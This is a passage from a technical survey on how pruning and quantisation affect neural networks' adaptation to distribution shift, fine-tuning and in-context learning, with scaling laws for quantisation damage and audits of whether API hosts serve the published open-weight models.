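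Corti and colleagues found both failures. On CIFAR-10-C, the unlabelled and supervised gradients agreed at low sparsity but began to oppose each other at 45% to 65% sparsity for the pruning methods and at about 75% for folding. At even higher sparsity, predictions became nearly uniform and the unlabelled gradient shrank toward zero. On ImageNet-C, the ResNet-18's unlabelled gradient was larger than the supervised one and opposed it from 1% sparsity. SPA did better on ViT-Base, where its gradient still agreed weakly with the supervised one at 46% sparsity under the three data-based pruning methods.

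Removing 1% of a network can hardly be the main reason for opposing gradients. Corti and colleagues suggest that SAR's objective may be poorly suited to this harder shift even before compression removes much capacity. Compression then makes adaptation worse.

They traced the opposition to confident mistakes that pass SAR's reliability filter. When they used the true labels to exclude these images, the cosine similarity rose to about 0.9 in every setting. This identifies the cause, but the rise follows almost automatically from the mathematics, because lowering the entropy of a correct prediction is nearly the same as raising the probability of the right class, as the first row of the example shows. Excluding the images this way is also not a practical remedy, since anyone who had the labels could train on them directly.

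The strong supervised results imply that a moderately compressed model can still fit the new data with its adjustable parameters but lacks a reliable training signal. A few labelled images from the new setting might therefore restore much of the lost ability, though the experiments did not test how many would be needed.

At high compression, supervised adaptation also collapsed, and earlier than in small dense networks of the same architecture trained from scratch. Corti and colleagues conclude that compression, rather than small size, causes the loss of adaptability. But the dense networks were fully trained at their final size, whereas the only repair Corti and colleagues describe for the compressed ResNets is recomputing normalisation statistics from four batches of training data. Hooker and colleagues and Liebenwein and colleagues trained their pruned networks much further, and networks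 prepared that way might adapt better.

Adaptability depended considerably on the compression method. Wanda and Taylor preserved it better than magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage. Wanda did so even though it relies on familiar calibration data, a possible weakness under shift. Optimal Brain Damage also uses data, so using data was not enough by itself. Of the two methods that use no data, folding did better than magnitude pruning. In ViT-Base at 39% sparsity, magnitude pruning left the worst layer with almost no similarity to the dense network, while folding allowed a substantial recovery.

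These experiments cover two architectures and artificial corruptions, but not unstructured pruning, quantisation or language models. Checks with milder corruptions gave similar results for the networks' representations.

### Adaptation after quantisation

Quantised models are hard to adapt in practice because rounding blocks the gradients and the integer software that runs these models usually doesn't compute them. Gradient-based methods also need memory to store intermediate activations. In the comparison by Deng and colleagues, entropy minimisation on the full-precision transformer needed 5,165 MB of memory, compared with 819 MB for prediction alone.

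Their method, ZOA, estimates the gradient from predictions alone. It runs a batch through the model, nudges all the adjustable parameters by small random amounts, and runs the batch again:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{L(\theta + c\,\epsilon) - L(\theta)}{c}\,\epsilon^{-1}$$

Here $\epsilon$ contains the random directions, $\epsilon^{-1}$ contains their reciprocals, and $c$ sets the size of the nudges. If adding 0.02 to a parameter raises the loss from 1.00 to 1.01, the estimated slope is 0.5. Since all the parameters move at once, the estimate for any one of them is very noisy. The loss combines entropy with the difference between activation statistics on new and clean images, so the method does not depend on confidence alone. ZOA also stores the adjustments it learned for earlier corruptions and reuses them.

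On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, one pass of ZOA raised the accuracy of the vision transformer ViT-B from 54.2% to 59.7% with 8-bit weights and activations, from 47.7% to 54.3% with 6 bits, and from 48.0% to 52.1% with 4 bits. By the tenth pass, the gains were 8.6, 8.6 and 5.4 points. The 4-bit model gained least, but Deng and colleagues quantised it with a different method, which may explain both its smaller gain and why it started slightly more accurate than the 6-bit model.

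*Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (Cha, Kwon and Lee, 2026) investigates the cause of the extra loss in quantised models. An activation quantiser keeps the grid that suited its calibration data. If corruption halves the standard deviation of a channel's activations, they occupy half as many grid points and lose one bit of resolution. In a 6-bit ViT-B, about a fifth of the channels lost at least half a bit.

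Their method, QuAR, stretches and shifts each channel back towards its old range before rounding:

$$\hat{x} = (1-\lambda)\,x + \lambda\left[(x - \mu_t)\frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_t} + \mu_s\right]$$

The mean $\mu_s$ and standard deviation $\sigma_s$ come from clean images, while $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are running estimates from the new images. If the mean moves from 0 to 1 and the standard deviation falls from 2 to 1, the full correction turns an activation of 3 into 4. Inside the network, QuAR applies only half the correction ($\lambda = 0.5$), which gives 3.5. It needs no gradients and doesn't change the model's parameters.

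The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity.

| Weights and activations | Without adaptation | With QuAR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 55.6% | about 59.4% | 3.8 |
| 8 bits | 54.4% | 60.4% | 6.1 |
| 6 bits | 47.7% | 54.4% | 6.7 |
| 4 bits | 47.3% | 53.6% | 6.3 |
| 3 bits | 28.4% | 36.0% | 7.6 |

The quantised models gained more from QuAR than the full-precision one, but this doesn't show that they are more adaptable in general, because QuAR partly repairs damage that only quantised models have. NEO, a simpler method that only recentres the final features, is a fairer test of general adaptability. Its gains were between 3.0 and 3.7 points at every precision from 8 bits to 3, so there is little sign that coarser rounding reduced the models' ability to benefit. But most of the damage at 3 bits remained, and the adapted 3-bit model was still about 23 points behind the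 adapted full-precision one.

Compression may hurt entropy minimisation more. Cha and colleagues ran the basic method on their 6-bit ViT-B, using an approximate gradient in place of the missing one, and accuracy rose by 2.4 points. In tests by Deng and colleagues, a full-precision transformer gained 4.1 points when they reset it after each corruption, although the two studies' test conditions may differ. SPA raised the same 6-bit model's accuracy from 47.7% to 59.1%, above that of the full-precision model without adaptation. But it needed a full-precision component and about 15 times the memory of ordinary prediction, and its results became erratic when a few classes dominated each batch.

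These measurements also test the margin argument. Cha and colleagues found that corruption shrank the unquantised model's margins by 46%, while the ordinary rounding error stayed the same. In the layers they corrected, no more than 0.1% of activations fell outside the calibrated range. The same rounding error therefore changed more answers, since more of them had small margins. At 3 bits, quantisation made the drop in accuracy under corruption 1.7 times as large.

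Gains on other kinds of shift varied. With 6 bits, QuAR added 5.5 points on sketches but 0.7 on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic and other renditions. Accuracy also depended on which blocks QuAR corrected. Correcting the last four of the transformer's 12 blocks, without the correction to the final features, raised accuracy to 53.4%, while correcting the first four lowered it to 32.1%, well below the unadapted model.

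The pruned networks' gains from adaptation shrank towards zero as compression increased, while the quantised models' gains did not. However, no experiment here compares pruning and quantisation at equal size with the same adaptation method.

### Fine-tuning pruned networks on new tasks

Labels provide a more reliable training signal, and pruned networks adapt much better with them. In *How Well Do Sparse ImageNet Models Transfer?*, Iofinova, Peste and colleagues (2021) took convolutional networks pruned on ImageNet by removing individual weights and transferred them to twelve other image tasks. The sparse networks could match or outperform dense ones, even at high sparsity, though results differed significantly between pruning methods.

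By contrast, Shen and colleagues' pruned networks did badly on Office-31, but those networks had lost whole filters and been retrained on a small set of photographs. Iofinova and colleagues tested networks that had lost only individual weights, selected using ImageNet's much larger and more varied set of images. They also trained their networks on the new tasks, while Shen and colleagues tested theirs on images from new sources without further training.

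Studies of lottery tickets also suggest that broad data help when choosing what to prune. In *One Ticket to Win Them All* (2019), Morcos and colleagues found sparse subnetworks on one image dataset and trained them on others. These subnetworks often did nearly as well as ones found on the new dataset, and those from larger datasets tended to transfer better. Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (2020). Subnetworks found with BERT's pretraining task, with 70% of the weights removed, transferred to all the language tasks they tried, while subnetworks found on a single language task transferred poorly or not at all.

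### Small weights and difficult tasks

Yin and colleagues reported less optimistic results for language models in the *Junk DNA Hypothesis* (2023). They removed the smallest pretrained weights and compared the damage on tasks of different difficulty. Performance on easy tasks held up under considerable pruning, but performance on difficult tasks fell steadily as more weights were removed, and further training on the task did not restore it. The damage from quantisation was not as clearly related to task difficulty.

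If small weights hold knowledge that only difficult tasks need, a pruned model could do well on a standard set of fine-tuning tests and still fail on harder tasks. The margin argument could also explain part of this pattern, but it explains less well why further training fails to repair the damage. That failure is the best evidence that pruning removed something the task data could not replace.

An experiment on image classifiers suggests that some small weights are easy to replace. In *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning*, Coetzer, Schreuder and Bosman (2026) reset the smallest 5%, 10% or 25% of a network's pretrained weights before fine-tuning it, because they thought weights near zero might learn too slowly on a new task. On a dataset of textures, resetting 10% of the weights to the average pretrained value raised the accuracy of a network with 0.5 million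 weights from 57.9% to 60.4%. On brain scans, the unmodified network scored 96.1% and the best reset version scored 95.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The texture gain had a p-value of 0.038, but it came from the best of 12 reset settings. If no setting had a real effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The texture gain was also the only significant accuracy gain for this small network on the three datasets.

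The experiment does not contradict Yin and colleagues, because reset weights remain in the network and can learn new values, while pruned weights are gone. The tasks may also have been too easy to require whatever the small weights stored.

### Learning a new domain and forgetting the old one

Cosentino (2026), in *PLATE*, tested whether compression affects how well a language model learns new data during fine-tuning and how much it forgets. SliceGPT, a structured pruning method that deletes rows and columns of the weight matrices, first removed 20% or 30% of the model, Qwen2.5-3B. Cosentino then fine-tuned the compressed model on Middle English text and measured forgetting on Wikipedia text.

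PLATE adds a small trainable update to each layer's frozen weights:

$$\Delta W = B A Q^\top$$

Training changes only $A$. $B$ limits the update to output neurons that resemble others in the layer, and $Q$ limits it to input directions that the original weights use little. The update is meant to avoid interfering with existing knowledge, but this requires spare directions, which structured pruning tends to remove.

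Both compressed models learned the new domain, Middle English, and their perplexity on it fell by about 47% to 55%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose more in the model compressed by 30% than in the one compressed by 20%. The experiment compared only these two compressed models, so it doesn't show how much more either one forgets than the dense original.

Percentage falls in perplexity can also make a damaged model look better than it is. A model that goes from a perplexity of 200 to 100 improves by 50%, while one that goes from 100 to 60 improves by only 40% but ends up predicting the text much better. The extra forgetting may also be specific to PLATE, which relies on the redundancy that SliceGPT removes. Running an ordinary fine-tuning method on the same compressed models would help show whether it is.

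Even without compression, the fine-tuning method greatly affects how much of its earlier ability a model loses. LoRA, the most common lightweight method, trains a small correction to each weight matrix without protecting old knowledge. When Cosentino trained the dense Qwen2.5-7B on reasoning problems, LoRA and PLATE both raised its scores on mathematics tests by about 13 points. But LoRA lowered its score on an instruction-following test by about 16 points, while PLATE hardly lowered it.

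LoRA may also be a poor way to repair pruned models. In *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B with Wanda and tested it on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. LoRA recovered only part of the lost accuracy. They then compared the outputs of individual attention heads before and after pruning, averaged the main components of the difference, and added the result back to selected heads. This recovered much more, without replacing any pruned weights.

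A model can evidently look unable to recover when the fine-tuning method is searching among the wrong changes. But the test is narrow. It applies the same correction to every question, so some of the gain could come from undoing a tendency to answer "yes" or "no" too often. It also requires access to the original model. Feng and colleagues report that their full method, which learns how strongly to restore each component, recovers performance on specific tasks at higher pruning ratios, where other lightweight methods often fail.

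### Learning from examples in the prompt

A language model can also adapt without changing its weights. If a prompt contains several reviews labelled "A" or "B", the model can infer what the labels mean and apply them to the next review. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023), Jin and colleagues compared this ability with factual recall. They tested models with weights removed after training and models trained at different sizes, using tasks designed to separate recall of facts learned in pretraining from use of information in the prompt.

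Factual recall fell significantly once a model had lost more than 30% of its weights. Models largely kept their ability to use information in the prompt after losing 60% to 70%, on tasks as different as finding an answer in a long passage and learning a mathematical function from examples. Smaller dense models showed the same pattern, so the cause seems to be the number of weights rather than pruning in particular.

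One plausible explanation is that each fact must be stored separately, while the same mechanism for finding and copying information works for many prompts. *Compressing LLMs* (2023) reached a similar conclusion from its own benchmark, where pruned models that did badly on knowledge questions could still find answers in supplied text and write summaries at 50% sparsity or more.

A pruned model may therefore answer questions about a new subject better when the prompt supplies the facts than when the model has to recall them. But even a model that can use the facts in a prompt may reason poorly over many steps, as von Rad and colleagues' pruned Llama did on maths problems that state the facts needed to solve them.

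### Pruning in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, pruning can make a network learn better. An agent learns from the results of its own actions, so its training data change as its behaviour improves. As the data change, large dense networks often gradually lose plasticity, the ability to learn from new data, and some of their neurons stop responding.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues (*In Value-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Pruned Network Is a Good Network*, 2024) applied gradual magnitude pruning to agents that learn to estimate the value of each action. The pruned agents performed much better than dense ones while using a small fraction of the weights. Ma and colleagues (*Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) removed a share of the weights at random, once, before training. As network size increased, the sparse networks kept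 improving past the point where dense ones had stopped, and they lost less plasticity.

These results are strong evidence that a network doesn't need all its weights to keep learning. But they may not apply to compressing a finished model, because these agents' networks were pruned before or during training, and the remaining weights had plenty of time to adjust. Random pruning before training also has no learned information to destroy, whereas compressing a finished classifier or language model can damage what is already stored across its weights, usually with little further training to repair it.

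The dense agents were losing plasticity because of how they trained, so sparsity could help by reducing that loss. A finished model that only makes predictions, by contrast, isn't training, and one that later adapts without labels has no reward to correct its mistakes. A closer test would prune a fully trained agent, change the rules of its game, and compare how quickly the pruned and dense versions learn the new rules.

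## How model size and length of training change the damage

Two models of the same size can lose very different amounts of accuracy when compressed in the same way. To find out why, researchers compress many models, or many checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of one training run), and look for what the most damaged ones have in common. Most of these studies test quantisation and measure loss or perplexity on text similar to the training data, so they show how much compression degrades a model in general. The results more relevant to distribution shift concern office photographs, rare words and Finnish health records.

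### A scaling law for quantisation

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained language models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens of web text, then quantised the weights with GPTQ. The damage, measured as the rise in loss on held-out text from the same source, closely followed the formula

$$\delta = C\,\frac{D^{\gamma_D}}{N^{\gamma_N}}\,e^{-P/\gamma}$$

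Here $D$ is the number of training tokens, $N$ the number of parameters and $P$ the number of bits per weight after quantisation. $C$ and the three $\gamma$s are positive constants fitted to the results. Since $\gamma_D$ (0.51) and $\gamma_N$ (0.34) are fairly similar, the damage depends roughly on $D/N$, the number of training tokens per parameter. AWQ and plain rounding followed the same pattern, with somewhat different constants.

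| Change, with everything else fixed | Damage is multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Twice the training tokens | 1.42 |
| Ten times the training tokens | 3.2 |
| Twice the parameters | 0.79 |
| Twice the tokens and twice the parameters | 1.12 |
| One bit fewer per weight | 5.4 |

The effect of removing a bit is somewhat larger than the fourfold rise that the loss expansion predicts.

Developers often train small models on far more than the roughly 20 tokens per parameter that make the best use of training compute, because small models take less compute to run. Llama-3-8B, for example, was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter. According to the formula, using 100 times the data makes the damage about 10 times as large, and keeping 1.4 more bits per weight would offset the extra damage. These estimates extrapolate from experiments that stopped at about 1,000 tokens per parameter and used far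 smaller models.

More data also lowers the loss before quantisation, but each additional token helps less while the damage keeps growing. Past some point, further training makes the quantised model worse. Kumar and colleagues observed this in a model with 30 million parameters. With their constants, each extra bit of precision allows 5.4 times as much data before that point, while doubling the parameters allows only 1.27 times as much. At 8 bits, reaching it would take an unrealistic amount of data.

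*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reached a similar conclusion from saved checkpoints and suggested a cause. Early in training, the weights still fluctuate widely, so the model has to work even as they change. Later they vary within a narrow range, and coarse rounding pushes them outside it. But the learning rate also affects how widely the weights fluctuate.

### Separating data from the learning rate

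Training schedules usually lower the learning rate towards the end. The common cosine schedule lowers it smoothly for almost the whole run, so a later checkpoint has seen more data and has a lower learning rate. Kumar and colleagues trained a separate model to completion for each amount of data, but their longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) argues that the learning rate explains most of the damage that both earlier studies attributed to data.

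Some newer models make it possible to separate the effect of training data from that of a falling learning rate, because their developers hold the learning rate constant for most of training and then lower it quickly. If the data cause the damage, it should grow throughout the constant phase. If the falling learning rate causes it, the damage should stay level during that phase and jump when the rate drops.

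Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues followed the damage from quantisation through the training of several models. In SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, the damage from 4-bit quantisation rose early in training, stayed roughly level for most of 10 trillion tokens and jumped when the learning rate fell. For OLMo2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the learning rate followed a cosine schedule and then a short, steep decay. The damage from 3-bit quantisation grew slowly in the first phase and sharply in the second. In the other models, one of which had trained on 15 trillion tokens, the damage also increased as the learning rate fell, though two of them behaved erratically.

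These figures are relative increases in loss on web text. SmolLM3's average accuracy on 12 benchmarks followed a similar but noisier pattern at 3 bits. The accuracy measure somewhat exaggerates damage late in training, because it divides the drop in accuracy by the original model's error rate. A 3-point drop counts as 7.5% if the original model's accuracy was 60%, and as 10% if it was 70%.

The open models alone can't settle the question, because OLMo2's developers switched to higher-quality data when they began the steep learning-rate decay. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues therefore trained their own 160-million-parameter models on a single dataset. They lowered the learning rate at different points, so the training runs ranged from about 10 to 100 billion tokens, and the damage after the decay was similar each time. This is good evidence that the damage doesn't simply depend on the amount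 of training data.

They also repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment on models with 70 and 160 million parameters. With a cosine schedule, the damage again grew with more training data. With a constant learning rate and a final decay, it grew more slowly in the smaller model and not at all in the larger one. Kumar and colleagues had tested both linear and cosine schedules, but both lower the learning rate for most of the run, so comparing them couldn't reveal the effect of keeping it constant.

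The amount of training data may still have some effect. Quantisation damage rose slightly even while the learning rate was constant, and it kept growing with more data in the 70-million-parameter model, which was trained on more than twice as many tokens per parameter as the larger model. The learning rate at the end of training doesn't fully explain the damage either, because one cosine run with a high peak learning rate had both a lower loss and less quantisation damage than runs with a constant rate and a final decay.

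In *When Flat Minima Fail*, Armstrong (2026) proposes a different trigger for the damage. Armstrong used plain rounding to quantise 154 checkpoints of Pythia-160M, a small language model trained with a cosine schedule. The table shows how much quantisation raised perplexity on text from the training distribution.

| Training step | Learning rate, share of peak | Perplexity before quantisation | Rise at 4 bits | Rise at 8 bits |
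|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 91% | 35.7 | 9.1% | 0.04% |
| 77,000 | 50% | 33.4 | 12.7% | 0.11% |
| 100,000 | 29% | 34.0 | 47.0% | 0.20% |
| 120,000 | 16% | 34.9 | 158.4% | 0.56% |
| 143,000 | 10% | 35.3 | 517.1% | 0.79% |

The damage from 4-bit quantization began to rise sharply soon after perplexity stopped improving, when the learning rate was still 45% of its peak. Armstrong concludes that continued training after convergence caused the increase. But the learning rate was falling the whole time, and the timing in a single run can't rule that out as the cause.

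Armstrong also restarted training from step 70,000 with different learning-rate schedules. Repeatedly raising the learning rate to its peak led to a 16.7% rise in perplexity at 4 bits, compared with 12.3% under the original schedule. This may not count against the learning-rate explanation, because the rate decayed again after each increase and the final measurement came at the end of a decay. The restarted runs also used far less text per step, and they did not reproduce the collapse they were meant to explain. With the original schedule, the rise was only 12.3% at step 100,000, where the original run had reached 47%.

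### Training choices that reduced the damage

In experiments by Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, a higher peak learning rate reduced the damage from quantisation. Models trained with peaks of 0.001 and 0.003 had similar losses before quantisation, but the higher rate led to less degradation at low precision. The same pattern appeared in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens. Stronger weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, also helped, but less.

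Averaging checkpoints can partly replace the final learning-rate decay. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues kept the learning rate constant and averaged the weights of five checkpoints saved 500 steps apart. Before quantisation, the averaged model was worse than models trained with a normal decay, but at 3 bits it beat all of them. The released version of SmolLM3 is an average of two models and degraded less at 3 bits than either of them.

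The best way to average checkpoints depends on the rounding precision. *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in which averaging removes random noise from the weights but also brings back older, less trained values. Giving five checkpoints equal shares leaves 20% of the noise variance, and their average age is 2 checkpoints. Raising the shares in equal steps from oldest to newest leaves 24% of the noise variance but lowers the average age to 1.3. According to the paper's theory, the coarser the rounding, the more noise matters relative to age. In a 125-million-parameter model, the ranking of these two methods did reverse between 4 bits and 2 bits.

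Curvature is a plausible explanation for the benefits. In the loss expansion, the expected damage from rounding is proportional to the total curvature of the loss. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that total curvature, much like the damage, stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly when the learning rate fell. Higher peak learning rates and checkpoint averaging both led to flatter minima. Flatter minima might also help under distribution shift, but these experiments did not test that.

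Training after pretraining also changes the damage. In SmolLM3, training on longer texts reduced the damage at 3 bits, training on general reasoning then greatly increased it, and instruction training reduced it again. A law fitted to models that have only been pretrained may therefore poorly predict the damage to a finished chat model.

### Why larger models usually lose less

Larger models generally tolerate a given level of compression better. Sun and colleagues showed this with pruned LLaMA models, and Singh and colleagues showed it with rare-word tests. In such comparisons, size is hard to separate from training length, because a larger model trained on the same text has fewer training tokens per parameter.

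Shen and colleagues did test distribution shift in their Office-31 experiment, and they found the opposite after pruning ResNet-152 and ResNet-18 to the same size. But they compressed the larger network much more heavily, removing 92% of ResNet-152's weights and only about 60% of ResNet-18's.

Training also builds up some protection against rounding. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) compared the rounding error entering each block of layers with the error the block added. The two were almost unrelated at the start of training, but in later checkpoints of OLMo3-7B and two Pythia models, they tended to point in opposite directions and partly cancelled.

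### Damage and repair in retrieval heads

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of compensation changes with model size. They used sentences such as "Anna and Ben were in the park, and Ben threw the ball to", where the next word should be "Anna". Attention heads called retrieval heads find the right name in the prompt and raise its score. Copy-suppression heads lower the score of a name the model is about to predict. Gupta and colleagues measured the right name's score minus the repeated name's score.

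They switched off some of the retrieval heads and recorded two quantities. The deficit $D$ is the contribution those heads had made to the score difference, and the harm $H$ is how much the difference actually fell. If the rest of the network did not react, the two would be equal. Any gap between them is repair:

$$D - H = R + B + N$$

$R$ comes from the copy-suppression heads, which subtract less when there is less to suppress. $B$ is the change in what all other heads and layers contribute. $N$ is an effect of the final normalisation and is usually small.

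The test used six Pythia models, all trained on the same text in the same order. The larger models have more retrieval heads, so the intervention was adjusted to make the deficit about 0.8 in each. The table leaves out the normalisation term.

| Parameters | Deficit | Repair by suppression heads | Repair by other parts | Harm left | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | −0.07 | 108% |
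| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smaller models recovered to slightly above their original scores, while the two largest recovered about a third of what they had lost. Most of this drop in recovery occurs between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The smallest model also relied on a different kind of repair from the next two. Each size had only one training run, so it is hard to know how much of these differences is due to size itself.

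Quantising the retrieval heads to 4 bits gave a similar pattern. The share of the deficit that remained as harm rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest, and from 41% to 98% in the OPT family. Pruning gave weaker evidence for this pattern. When Gupta and colleagues removed half of the eligible attention heads at random, repair showed no clear trend with model size. Repair fell with size only when they searched up to 200,000 random selections and used those that removed the most important retrieval heads.

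After the damage, the 12-billion-parameter model would still choose the right name on nearly every prompt. Its score difference fell from about 4.3 to 3.7, which lowered the odds of the right name over the wrong one from about 75:1 to about 42:1. These results do not show that compression makes larger models less accurate overall.

The experiment also sets the damage to be equal across models, which ordinary compression does not do. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, even quantising 170 retrieval heads to 4 bits did not produce a deficit of 0.5. Suppose quantisation causes a deficit of 1.0 in a small model that repairs 90% of it, and a deficit of 0.1 in a large model that repairs 10%. The remaining deficits are then almost the same, at 0.10 and 0.09. Larger models can therefore lose less performance overall even if they repair a smaller share of the damage, as the law of Kumar and colleagues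 would predict.

The prompts were also short, ordinary sentences, and the compression tests left the copy-suppression heads intact, whereas practical methods would not. The evidence does support the narrower warning that a compression method which seems harmless in a small model still needs testing in a large one.

### A large compressed model or a small uncompressed one

When memory is fixed, the choice is often between a large, heavily compressed model and a small, uncompressed one. Ignoring overheads, $N$ weights at $P$ bits take $NP/8$ bytes, so 4 billion weights at 16 bits need the same 8 GB as 16 billion at 4 bits.

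For models trained with rounded weights, Kumar and colleagues describe the loss of precision as a loss of parameters:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\left(1 - e^{-P/\gamma_w}\right)$$

With their constants, a 4-bit weight counts as roughly three quarters of a 16-bit one, so fitting four times as many weights in the same memory gives about three times as many effective parameters. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) bases its scaling law for quantisation-aware training on a similar count of effective parameters. Such laws predict loss on text like the training data. Quantising a finished model can do more damage than quantisation-aware training.

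*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) argues that the best accuracy for a given size comes from quantising the largest possible model, and describes a model built this way. Its developers stored the experts (blocks that the model uses only some of for each token) at about 2 bits per weight. They then used distillation to recover accuracy, though they weren't trying to match the 16-bit version.

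Comparisons of finished models often favour the larger one too. In *Not All Bits Are Equal* (2025), a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters at 4 bits beat one with 1.7 billion at 8 bits, even though the smaller model could write 18,000 tokens per answer and the larger one only 10,000. Beyond about 4 billion parameters at 8 bits, using extra memory for longer answers helped more than using it for a larger model.

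*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) found that a 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model at 4 bits was more accurate, smaller and faster than the 4-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. The 9-billion-parameter model scored 80.0% at 4 bits and 81.3% at 16 bits. However, the 4-billion-parameter model scored about 8 points lower at 16 bits than at 4 bits. That difference could be due to chance, in which case the 4-billion-parameter model's 16-bit score may understate its ability.

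A larger model can be less accurate than a smaller one from another family. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B at 4 bits answered 92.1% of questions correctly using 53.6 GB of memory. Qwen3-30B answered 95.1% correctly at 16 bits using 61.8 GB, and 94.1% at 4 bits using 20.5 GB. Finnish health records are probably rare in both models' training text, so these results are some evidence about performance on unfamiliar data, but the models differ in much more than size and precision.

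In the rare-word test by Singh and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B at 2.6 bits correctly defined 87% of the words, the same share as Qwen2.5-1.5B at 16 bits. The 7B model's weights need roughly 2.3 GB, and the 1.5B model's need about 3 GB. In the Llama 3.2 family, the 3-billion-parameter model at 2.6 bits scored 77%, compared with 82% for the 1-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, but used about half the memory. Heavily quantising a larger model therefore wasn't clearly worse for rare words than using a smaller model at 16 bits.

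Pruning a larger model is riskier than using a smaller dense one. LLaMA-65B with half its weights removed beat the dense 30B model when the pruning was unstructured, but not when it followed the 2:4 pattern. Corti and colleagues' heavily pruned classifiers lost their adaptability sooner than small dense ones did.

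## Evidence from models in service

Models in service could provide the most direct evidence about compression and distribution shift, because they meet inputs that nobody selected for a test, but users can rarely collect this evidence. Many reach language models through a company's API, and the company may not disclose how many bits it uses per weight. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, offer the best chance of a comparison because several companies often host the same one, and researchers can test each hosted version against a copy they run themselves.

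### Comparing an endpoint with the published weights

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. They sent the same prompts to an endpoint and to a reference copy of the model, and collected about ten answers per prompt from each. They scored the similarity $k$ of two answers by counting the positions at which both had the same character. The distance between the two sets of answers is

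$$d = \mathbb{E}[k(p,p')] + \mathbb{E}[k(q,q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(p,q)]$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are reference answers and $q$ and $q'$ are the endpoint's answers to the same prompt. Suppose similarity averages 0.10 between two reference answers, 0.14 between two endpoint answers and 0.09 between one of each. Then $d$ is 0.06. If the endpoint serves the reference model, the three averages should be about equal and $d$ should be close to zero. The test flags an endpoint when $d$ is larger than chance would normally produce.

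Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had quantised or watermarked themselves, where its median detection rate was 77.4%. In summer 2024 they applied it to 31 endpoints through which nine companies served four Llama models. On 11 of them, the answers differed significantly from those of both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of the published weights. Perplexity ran four of the 11 and Amazon Bedrock three.

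The result could depend on the prompts. Groq's endpoint for Llama-3.1-8B passed the test when it continued Wikipedia text or followed general instructions, but failed when it was given programming problems. Testing an endpoint with only one kind of prompt can therefore miss a change that affects its output on other kinds.

A failed test does not show that the host quantised the model. Perplexity's answers varied less than the reference model's, which a different sampling setting could explain. Fireworks, which had one flagged endpoint, disclosed that it sometimes reused stored answers to similar prompts. Together AI disclosed that it used quantisation, yet its endpoints passed every test. (Liang co-founded Together, but the paper states that the company did not see the results before publication.) A difference also need not mean lower quality. On the programming problems, the distance between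 two endpoints explained only 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that the same kind of test detected 8-bit quantisation of smaller models less than 20% of the time. Text classifiers they trained to tell the 8-bit models' answers from the originals' did no better than guessing. Differences in inference software could also make the test flag a host that was serving the original model.

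*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026), an audit from October 2026, found differences on a similar scale. Parikh asked 96 endpoints for 13 open models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a color", then compared each endpoint's answers with those from other hosts of the same model. The answers differed significantly on 22 endpoints. The claimed model was still the best match for 18 of these. One of the other four was serving Gemma 4 under the name Llama 4 Maverick.

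Some of the differences had visible causes other than precision. Of the 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 wrote out reasoning on at least 99% of requests and three never did. According to billing records, 19 endpoints charged for more input text than their peers did for the same message, which suggests that the host had added hidden instructions or used a different chat template (the format that marks who is speaking). Parikh also cites *AgentProv*, in which hidden instructions caused Gao and colleagues' test to reject honest models 67% of the time.

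### The same model on different hosts

Comparisons on ordinary tasks better show how these differences affect users. Kimi K2, an open-weight model, performed inconsistently across hosts, according to *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) by its developer, Moonshot AI. Moonshot therefore published a test that sends each host a fixed set of conversations and compares its use of external tools, such as a search function, with that of Moonshot's own API (EvalScope, *K2-Vendor-Verifier*). Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) report in *DiFR* that some hosts reached only 61% to 72% similarity.

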